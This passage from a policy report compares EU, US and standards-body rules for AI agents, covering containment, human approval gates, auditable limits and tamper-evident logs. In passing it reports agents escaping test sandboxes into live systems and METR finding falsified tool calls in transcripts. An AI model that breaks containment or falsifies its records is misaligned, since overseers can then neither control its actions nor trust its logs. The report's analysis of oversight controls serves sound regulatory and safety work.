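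Nannini and colleagues argue that if an agent can call tools, any standard that implements Article 15 must address limiting the agent's privileges outside the model, though the article does not say so explicitly. Limiting privileges this way is sound engineering, and their reading is plausible, but a provider could dispute it until a standard or a court settles the matter.

Legislators were more specific about sexual images made without consent. The Omnibus bans AI systems that foreseeably generate such images of real people, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this. Its recitals list examples of safeguards, including output controls, guardrails on prompts while the system runs, and abuse detection. These examples are optional, but an auditor could start by checking for them. A similar list for agents could include outbound network blocks, short-lived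 credentials and spending caps.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes models above the Act's compute threshold. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, placing on the market or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 has no counterpart to Article 15's duty of resilience. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in both articles.

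The Article 55 duties fall on the company that provides the model. A bank that builds a payment agent on someone else's model has none of these duties, even though it chooses the agent's credentials and spending limits. Reed and colleagues observe that a model developer probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, gives the current detail. It is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Refusing to sign doesn't remove any legal duty, because a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must still show the Commission "alternative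 adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*.

Most of the Code's safety chapter consists of process rules. Signatories write a safety framework, assess four specified risks (among them loss of control and cyberattack), and apply mitigations they consider appropriate. The Code's examples of mitigations include staged access to a model and, for groups of agents, special communication protocols and ways of identifying models, but signatories may choose other measures.

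Commitment 8 of the Code concerns management rather than engineering. It requires a provider to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) adds a detailed checklist for allocating these responsibilities. The responsibilities matter, since OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face breach and did not stop the runs, but completing the checklist would not prevent a company from giving every agent the same credential.

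### Testing and internal use under the Act

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that models used only for research or prototyping before release fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model.

The Hugging Face breach involved one public model and one unreleased model. The Act's exclusion for testing before release did not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, assuming that OpenAI offered it in the EU. The exclusion could cover the unreleased internal research model unless the breach counted as real-world testing, which the exclusion leaves out. The breach reached Hugging Face's live systems, but the Act treats real-world testing as a planned activity with a written plan, and an accidental escape does not fit that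 description well.

The EU AI Act covers some systems that companies build only for internal use. A company that builds a recruitment agent for its own use in the EU is putting it into service, so the high-risk rules apply. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a Commission question-and-answer document, describes an exemption for some purely internal uses of general-purpose models, but the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. A developer that runs an unreleased model only in American data centres could still argue that it has neither placed the model on the EU market nor put it into service there.

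### Whether the Act reaches emergent failures

The Commission considers the Act sufficient. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU has adequate tools against AI systems that escape control and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

The EU AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with "other systems, including other AI systems", and Article 15 also refers to interaction with other systems. Article 9 therefore already requires a high-risk provider to consider failures that appear only when systems interact, if it can reasonably foresee them.

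Nannini and colleagues also think the Act addresses the risks of agents in principle, but they find a gap in practice. An agent with a memory can behave differently after six months of use. A provider that cannot trace the change cannot tell whether the system is still the one it assessed. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On that reading, a provider could not lawfully put such an agent on sale for use in recruitment after December 2027, a stricter result than many prescribed mechanisms would produce.

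Regulation assigns responsibility to companies on the assumption that they can predict and control their risks. Reed and colleagues doubt this assumption, arguing that autonomous AI weakens both abilities. They also warn that similar agents at different firms may converge on the same strategy. The Future Society, a policy organisation that Nannini and colleagues cite, predicted that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

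The hypothetical payment-network failure shows the limit of Virkkunen's argument. None of the ten thousand invoice agents is high-risk, so Articles 9 and 15 do not apply. Article 55 covers only risks specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and retrying a failed payment needs no such capability. The Act can cover an emergent failure inside one high-risk system or one powerful model, but it has no rule for the combined effect of many ordinary agents. Sector-wide stress tests would be a better way to find such failures. Reed and colleagues report that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for finance.

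Enforcement is also at an early stage. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that the Commission has sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including Chinese ones, and copyright questions to about twenty.

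On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This weakens the claim that the existing rules are sufficient, because Article 55 depends on companies to find and report their own failures. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes an open letter in which three policy groups make a similar point. They want full enforcement of the existing rules, but also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

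### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, applies mitigations and protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. SB 53 also addresses developers' internal use of their models more clearly than the EU Act does, requiring the framework to cover the risks of that use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

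The law doesn't specify an isolation method, credential lifetime or rate limit. But it makes a developer's published promises enforceable, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's framework had promised a separate credential for every testing agent, the shared credential could have been a violation. The drawback is that a developer takes less legal risk by promising "appropriate isolation" than by promising something an auditor could test.

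New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model of published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315. Analysts at the law firm DLA Piper, cited by Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, say the federal proposals appear to draw on the laws of all three states.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who checks AI systems rather than how companies build them. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that certified developers get a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Better checking would help enforce controls that the law already requires, but neither bill specified a control for agents.

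### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over pre-emption

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. Companies that only use another firm's AI tools would have the lightest duties. Outside review would be stronger than a published promise, but the bill would still mainly regulate process.

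The bill grew out of a June discussion draft that specified checks more precisely. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft required an audit every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Most of the argument has been about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Supporters want to avoid what Representative Erin Houchin called a "patchwork of fifty different state laws". The union federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to pre-emption in the June draft. Brad Carson, the advocacy group's president,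 described states as a "backstop" while Congress stalled (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes both sides).

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. A state could then have capped what a deployed agent may spend, but probably could not have required a developer to test its outbound connections before a training run. States would therefore have been unable to regulate the stage at which most of the well-documented incidents of 2026 happened. State laws contain few engineering duties today, and a federal ceiling would make it harder to add them.

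Trahan has since changed course, and on 19 November she outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, who sponsored the House kill-switch bill, also opposes overriding stricter state laws and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill. On 1 December Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. If the bill lapses in January, the new Democratic majority makes it more likely that its replacement will start from a federal floor.

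The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the voluntary alternative. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, so a company could decline to repair a serious fault its auditor found without any penalty under the accord. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can at least be taken to court.

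The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Who is bound | From when | Technical control named | Who can enforce | Testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Backup or fail-safe plans, as an option | National authorities, and in some cases the Commission | Own use in the EU covered; testing before release excluded, except in real-world conditions |
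| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | No specific control; adversarial testing and cybersecurity required | The Commission | Development risks covered for models on the market; unreleased research models largely excluded |
| Code of Practice | Signatories, by choice | Published 10 July 2025 | Examples only, such as staged access | The Commission, through Article 55 | As for Article 55 |
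| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Protection of unreleased weights, by a method the developer chooses | State attorney general | Internal use covered; no specific rules for containing tests |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | No specific containment method | State attorney general | Much as in California |
| White House accord | Six companies, by choice | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, unspecified | Nobody | No enforceable duty |

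## Proposed standards and the path from legal duty to testable control

Because the laws in force leave the choice of controls to companies, most of the technical detail has to come from standards. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to conform to the legal requirements which that standard covers. It must still obey the law, but a regulator who doubts its compliance carries more of the burden of proof. The first such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, took effect in October 2026. The European drafts on risk, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity were still unfinished in December, and the draft on risk lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

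### Six links from a duty to evidence

A complete standard would connect a legal duty to evidence in six steps. The duty sets out what the law requires. A control objective restates it as a condition that a system either meets or doesn't, and engineers build a mechanism to meet it. A measurable limit separates a pass from a fail, a test procedure specifies how to check the system against that limit, and the evidence lets someone who wasn't there check the result. If any step is missing, the others are less useful. Without a limit, for example, an auditor can time how long a company takes to cancel an agent's payment but can't say whether 36 minutes is a failure.

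Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not single out irreversible actions. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, the people who oversee such a system should understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or interrupt it when necessary. Suppose an employer's agent ranks job applicants, rejects the weakest and deletes their files. Article 14 will apply because recruitment is a high-risk use. But a recruiter who overrides a deletion later may have nothing left to restore, so in this case the oversight has to come before the files are deleted.

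| Link | What a complete standard would require of the recruitment agent | European documents in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | People can oversee the agent and override it | Article 14, from 2 December 2027 for this use |
| Control objective | No deletion takes effect until an authorised recruiter has approved it | Left to the provider's own risk analysis |
| Mechanism | The enforcement point holds every deletion call | Draft clauses on override, reversal and a safe state |
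| Measurable limit | No unapproved deletions; an approval lapses after 15 minutes; at most 20 requests an hour for each recruiter | The provider sets its own criteria |
| Test procedure | An auditor sends 300 unapproved deletion calls for dummy files, and all must fail | A draft clause on testing for excessive trust in the system |
| Evidence | A record of each call, the rule applied, the approver, the time and the result | A draft rule on how long to keep logs when harm is irreversible |

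The figures in the middle column are illustrative. If all 300 calls fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such calls would get through. This holds only if the test calls resemble those the agent might make, so the auditor should send some through a sub-agent, some as bulk deletions and some while the rule program is down. The auditor should also approve one deletion and then switch the file to check that the approval lapses.

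A careful provider could reach the same control objective through its own risk analysis, but a less careful one might decide that a weekly review of deleted files is enough. An auditor would then have to dispute the provider's judgement, with no requirement to cite. The gap at the limit is more serious because it affects every control a provider chooses, even when the mechanism is good.

### What the European standards settle

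CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard changes rather little for agents, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". It gives providers a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and mainly supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires a quality management system. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the legal requirements it covers. An employer's supplier could therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have to show separately that a recruiter can stop the agent.

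CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is the draft most relevant to setting limits. A provider that follows it would identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, choose controls in a set order of preference, verify them, and judge the remaining risk. The provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It therefore leaves the companies regulated by Article 9 to fill the article's main gap themselves.

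The scope of prEN 18228 also excludes some of the failures discussed earlier. The draft covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property or infrastructure only where it can affect these. It does not cover risks to an organisation itself, so the invoice company's possible loss of $8 million would not count. However, it repeats the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, so a provider would still have to consider at least some emergent failures.

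Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. These subjects are relevant to agents because an agent can make hundreds of calls before anyone reads an alert. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Any of these could come too late to prevent a deletion, and none of the three groups is named for approval in advance.

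The same draft does have a gate of this kind for one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. One clause covers technically preventing the system from issuing identifications that nobody has reviewed. The committee could write a similar clause for irreversible actions without inventing a new kind of control.

If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For the recruitment agent, that could mean many months, since a rejected applicant may not ask about the file until long after its deletion. The logs would help an investigator but would not prevent the deletion. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, so a provider could log that an agent stopped halfway through moving a database, a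 failure that checks on individual calls tend to miss.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, has the fullest treatment of tests, with clauses on adversarial testing, tests of whether attackers can corrupt training data or extract confidential information, red-team exercises, and acceptance criteria. Like the Article 15 rule it supports, it is aimed at unauthorised third parties, not at an agent that breaks out of its sandbox on its own initiative. The draft also leaves conventional security of the surrounding infrastructure to other standards. OpenAI's shared credential and the open connection in Anthropic's tests were both conventional faults, so a provider could pass every test in prEN 18282 with either fault in place.

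These drafts also have to work together, but in May 2026 they were not fully consistent. The risk draft relies on a "Part 1" that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. By then Part 1 covered only logging, and Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists transparency and human oversight as separate parts. A provider that followed the reference to Part 1 would find nothing on oversight there. The committee can easily correct this, but other mismatches may be harder to notice.

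The planned publication dates are 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. After publication, the Commission reviews each standard against the Act before it can be cited in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to citation. At the same pace, the logging standard would give a presumption of conformity from about 1 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment agents.

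To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that some AI standards could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. They would then leave comments from that enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The shortcut makes sense given the deadlines, but someone who asked for a numerical limit in 2026 might not see one until the second edition, even if the committee agreed.

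### Other frameworks for agents

The best-known international standard outside the EU system is ISO/IEC 42001, which organisations can use to manage their AI activities. Koch argues that a company can satisfy this type of governance framework while its agent has no meaningful controls at run time. Koch relies on public descriptions of the ISO documents rather than a clause-by-clause study, but the argument is still persuasive because a management standard has to suit firms that use AI only to forecast sales as well as firms whose agents move money.

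NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, offers a more promising way to set numerical limits. Many of its controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as how long a network connection may stay idle before the system closes it. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that would adapt the catalogue to AI, including separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay can fill in a blank for a whole class of systems, so one for agents could set a maximum credential lifetime that an auditor could check. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, does not itself set such limits.

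Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to require human approval before irreversible actions and gives permanent deletion and payments as examples. That advice supplies the objective and most of the mechanism that Article 14 leaves open. However, the framework is voluntary, and each organisation has to decide where to place checkpoints.

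A second Singaporean document, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework from the government's technology agency, starts from what an agent can do, such as run code or send messages. It sorts controls into three levels: cardinal controls that a team must implement, standard controls that it should implement or adapt, and best practices. A regulator could make the first level legally mandatory and leave the other two as guidance. The 2026 companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, offers ten principles. These can guide the choice of objectives, but an auditor would still need a mechanism, a limit and a test for each one.

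The agentic profile from the University of California, Berkeley, builds on NIST's AI risk management framework and keeps its four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies that already use the framework could adopt the profile without reorganising their paperwork. AIUC-1, a private certification standard for agents, puts more weight on repeated technical testing. The organisation behind it has a financial interest in whether certified agents fail, because the standard is linked to insurance, but it also has an interest in selling certificates.

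The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written a draft annex on catastrophic risk, which is closer to the failures considered here than a general management standard. Its controls may change, so a law should not refer to it yet, but contractors could use it as a checklist when they negotiate with suppliers.

### Koch's route from norms to controls

Koch proposes a method for turning a broad requirement into something an engineer can place in a system. The first step is to extract the objective from a standard, law or company policy. The second is to rewrite it as a control with seven parts:

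κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩.

For the recruitment agent, the parts could be:

- a, who acts: the recruitment agent;
- x, the kind of action: deletion;
- r, what it affects: one applicant's file;
- φ, the condition: a recruiter approved the deletion of this file within the past 15 minutes;
- δ, the decision: hold the call for a recruiter if the condition is false;
- ε, the evidence: a signed record of the approval and the deletion;
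- o, the accountable owner: the head of recruitment.

The third step is to use Koch's criteria for automatic checks to judge whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. The deletion rule meets them, but a duty to rank applicants fairly does not. Koch would handle that duty through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

In the fourth step, the company assigns the control to one or more layers: governance, design, run time or later assurance. The choice of layer can change the control itself. At the design layer, for example, the employer could remove the agent's power to delete files and instead let it archive them for 90 days. That would make most mistakes reversible and spare recruiters the approval requests. In the final step, the company names the evidence for the control and its owner. Koch treats a control that lacks either as hard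 to audit.

The seven parts cover most of the chain but leave out the test. They also have no separate place for a performance limit, such as how many unapproved calls may get through, although φ can hold a threshold for a single action. A regulator who adopted the method could add both to make a usable template for writing requirements.

Nobody has shown that Koch's method reduces failures. Koch describes the work as a position-plus-method paper, demonstrates the method on one hypothetical purchasing agent, and leaves trials on real deployments to future work. The paper cites experiments on particular controls, including one in which a guard built by Mou and colleagues reduced harmful tool calls by an average of 65%, but that result is evidence for the guard, not for Koch's method.

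A fair test would give two groups of engineering teams the same agent and written duties, but let only one group use the method. Testers could then send forbidden calls to both groups' systems and count how many took effect. Based on Koch's criteria, they could also measure such things as wrongly blocked actions, extra work for reviewers, and whether an outsider can tell which rule fired.

### AGENTSAFE

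Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), who all work at IBM, propose a fuller programme in *AGENTSAFE*. A company lists everything its agent can do, links each ability to a risk in a register, and attaches a rule, a test scenario and a measurement to each risk. For example, if a hospital's agent can read patient records, the register links that ability to the risk that the agent leaks identifiable data in a summary. The rule limits the agent to de-identified data, the scenario is designed to provoke a leak, and the measurement is the share of leaks that a monitor catches.

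The framework's nine components also include staged containment. The framework might slow the agent's calls after a mild anomaly, and pause the agent or cut off its access to sensitive resources after a worse one. The last resort is a permanent shutdown. After an incident, the agent can continue in read-only mode while staff investigate. The signed records of its actions support later audits and supply new test scenarios.

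Unlike most documents in this field, AGENTSAFE includes an example of a measurable limit that an auditor could test. A hospital could require the system to halt any unauthorised attempt to read patient records within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9% of the time. But 200 milliseconds is too long for this particular harm, because a database can return a record in a few milliseconds and the agent would have the data before the halt took effect. The enforcement point should refuse the request outright, and the halt should stop whatever the agent tries next.

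The planned tests are also too few to support the reliability figure. Khan and colleagues plan a bank of 50 to 100 scenarios. By the same calculation as for the 300-call test, 100 clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%, and demonstrating 99.9% reliability would take about 3,000 clean results. The company could run each of 100 scenarios 30 times, but it would learn little from the repetitions about situations outside the bank.

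The results feed into a single "risk coverage score", which the company can weight by severity. The score makes it easy to compare versions of an agent, but it can hide a critical failure. An agent that passes 99 scenarios and fails only the shutdown test could still score well. A regulator should set a separate pass mark for each critical control and ignore the total.

There is no evidence that either AGENTSAFE or Koch's method reduces failures. AGENTSAFE includes a validation plan but no results, and its healthcare and trading agents are illustrations. For now, both methods are most useful for finding gaps in a company's controls before an auditor does.

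### How the documents compare

The table applies the chain to the European standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and the two academic methods. None of them binds a company by itself. A harmonised standard comes closest because following it has a legal effect.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Mechanism | Limit | Test | Evidence | Multi-agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Voluntary; cited in the Official Journal | Quality management system | Outside its main purpose | Outside its main purpose | Management documentation | Outside its main purpose |
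| prEN 18228 | Draft | Order of preference for risk controls; provider chooses | Provider sets the acceptable risk | Test plan and reports | Risk management file | Foreseeable misuse through interaction with other AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft | Automatic logging | Logs kept until irreversible harm can be identified and attributed | No separate clause | Logs and technical documentation | Changes in inputs from connected systems |
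| prEN 18229-3 | Draft | Override, reversal, transition to a safe state | Clause on reaction time | Clause on excessive trust in the system | Technical documentation and instructions | No separate clause |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Measures against AI-specific attacks | Clause on acceptance criteria | Adversarial and red-team tests | Records of threats, measures and tests | No separate clause |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | AI management system | No run-time rule, on Koch's reading | No run-time test, on Koch's reading | Management records | No run-time rule, on Koch's reading |
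| Koch | Academic proposal | Allow, deny, escalate, log or rewrite a call | Organisation chooses | Evaluation criteria, without a trial | Named record and owner | Sub-agents and sequences of actions |
| Khan and colleagues | Academic proposal | Sandboxes, policy checks, staged containment | Example: halt within 200 milliseconds, 99.9% of the time | Bank of 50 to 100 scenarios | Signed records of actions | Communication and collusion between agents |

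The last column is the weakest. Where these documents deal with several agents, they mostly apply to the company that provides or runs those agents. In the payment-network case, hundreds of firms ran the agents, and no firm could see the total rate of retries. A standard for that failure would have to apply to the operator of the shared network, which may not provide any AI.

### Precise limits and general duties

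A precise standard lets an auditor fail a company, but its numerical limits can become inadequate as agents change. A credential that lasts five minutes permits 60 tool calls if an agent makes one every five seconds. If next year's agent makes ten a second, the company would still comply, but the same credential would permit 3,000 calls, increasing the exposure fiftyfold.

General standards avoid this problem by requiring an "appropriate" lifetime. They also suit more kinds of company and don't push everyone towards the same control with the same weakness. But under a general standard, two competent auditors can disagree about the same system, and a company under commercial pressure will tend to prefer the one who approves it.

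Some precise rules do last, such as the EU's five-second limit for alerts in automated trading, which has stayed in use since 2018 although trading technology has changed a great deal. That limit depends on how quickly a firm needs to know about a problem, not on a particular technology. Limits for agents would last longer if standards writers chose them the same way. For example, a cap on the number of irreversible actions an agent can take before someone could stop it would still work for faster agents, because they would reach it sooner.

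CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft also lets a provider use a different measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the measure in the technical documentation. This would work well with a fixed limit and a fixed test, because the provider would have to show that its alternative achieved the same result. Without them, the provider only has to justify its choice in writing.

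Numbers that depend on current technology belong in an annex that its owner can revise quickly. AIUC-1's owner updates it every quarter. The European system is much slower because a new edition needs drafting, an enquiry, and review by the Commission before it has legal effect. The Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing, which would be a reasonable fallback if the first editions lack usable limits.

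### Who writes the standards

Working groups within JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, draft the European standards. One of the groups handles cybersecurity, and the committee's Danish member provides the secretariat. National standards bodies from 34 countries belong to the CEN-CENELEC system, including seven from outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The EU also has a High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, with a workstream on AI. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the forum's "Sherpa" sub-groups do the technical preparatory work, which the forum later reviews and endorses.

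Companies that build agents have good reasons to take part, and the committees need their knowledge. They can also afford to pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which is harder for a union or a patients' group. Even an engineer acting in good faith will naturally argue for the word "appropriate" instead of a 15-minute limit if they know how difficult that limit would be for their own product, and there may be nobody at the meeting who has had to clean up after an agent.

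Public-interest groups have some influence. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But after a complaint, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for the process or its outcomes, which the Ombudsman found difficult to reconcile with recent case law. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission's later reply described its power to review finished standards. By that stage, the important choices about limits have usually been made, and refusing a weak standard would leave companies without one.

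China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also works on agents. It operates under state supervision, so the government can influence a draft from the start. In Singapore, public agencies wrote both the model framework and ARC. Both approaches can produce rules faster than a committee of 34 national bodies, but they may give companies and the public less opportunity to object.

Access to the text is a simpler problem. DIN sells the human oversight draft from €105.20 and invited German comments until 7 October 2026. The price is negligible for a large developer, but a recruiter who wants to know whether a supplier's agent gives her enough time to stop a deletion would have to buy the draft, and perhaps several of the standards it refers to.

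## Logs, tests and independent audits

An auditor who relies on a control has to establish that it exists, is switched on, and works. Each point needs its own evidence, because software often ships with a safeguard turned off. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) assessed 30 public software projects that contain agents. In three of the frameworks, the only safety shortfall was a safeguard that users had to switch on: human approval in one, a limit on steps in another, and a sandbox in the third.

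The table applies the three questions to a rule at the invoice company that holds every payment above $5,000 until a person approves it.

| Question | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule exist? | The rule's code, and its place in the path of every payment | Some payments may take another path |
| Is it switched on? | Settings from the live system, at a time the auditor chooses | Staff may change the setting the next day |
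| Does it work? | Unapproved test payments of $5,001 | Real agents and attackers may try something else |

An auditor is present for only a few days a year. Logs have to cover the rest.

### What a log has to contain

Suppose the company's agent paid $48,000 to a fraudster, and an auditor arrives a month later to find out why. For each tool call, she needs:

- the exact call, its result and the time;
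- the agent's identity, its parent agent and the token it used;
- the versions of the model, prompt, harness and rules in force at that moment;
- the facts that the enforcement point checked, such as the bank details then on the supplier register;
- the decision, the name of any approver and what the approver's screen displayed.

She cannot rerun the decision without the versions, because the company may have changed its rules since. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a record of changes to an agent's memory, which could explain why the agent treated the same supplier differently in June and July.

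When companies log an approval, they are most likely to leave out what the approver saw. A log with only a manager's name beside a $48,000 payment doesn't show whether she could see that the bank details had changed that morning. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough where people and AI share the work, since many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

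The agent must not be able to write or edit this record. METR found falsified tool calls in some of OpenAI's transcripts, so the enforcement point should write the log and send it to a server that no agent can reach. An opinion article in Observer draws the same lesson from Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after trader Nick Leeson hid losses of about £827 million. Leeson also controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades.

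### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. In a chained log, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone changes $48,000 to $4,800 in entry 41, that entry no longer matches its fingerprint. They can replace that fingerprint, but then entry 42 fails to match, because its fingerprint depends on the old one. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every later fingerprint.

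An intruder who controls the log server can alter an entry and recompute every later fingerprint in seconds. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside its control, such as the auditor. If it does so every minute and the agent makes one call every five seconds, an intruder can rewrite at most the last 12 entries without contradicting the outside copy. Whoever holds that copy can also detect whether entries have been deleted from the end of the log, which the chain alone would not show.

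Chaining log entries does not ensure that they are true or reveal entries that were never written. To find missing entries, the auditor should check that each payment on the bank's statement appears in the log. Before making a high-impact call, the harness can wait for the log server to confirm that it has stored the entry. The agent then stops when the log server fails, which is inconvenient but prevents unrecorded payments.

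### Article 12 and the conflict with privacy

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The level of traceability must suit the system's purpose. The duty begins on the same dates as the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 and August 2028.

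artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 specifies nothing comparable for a recruitment agent, and it doesn't require any log to be tamper-evident. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests that a log of each output, with its inputs and related details, can serve all three purposes, but a provider could keep such a log in a file that its own agent can edit.

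Standards may fill this gap. CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, which went to national standards bodies for comment in May, has a clause on log protection and privacy. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that a parallel international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists a planned publication date of 14 June 2027.

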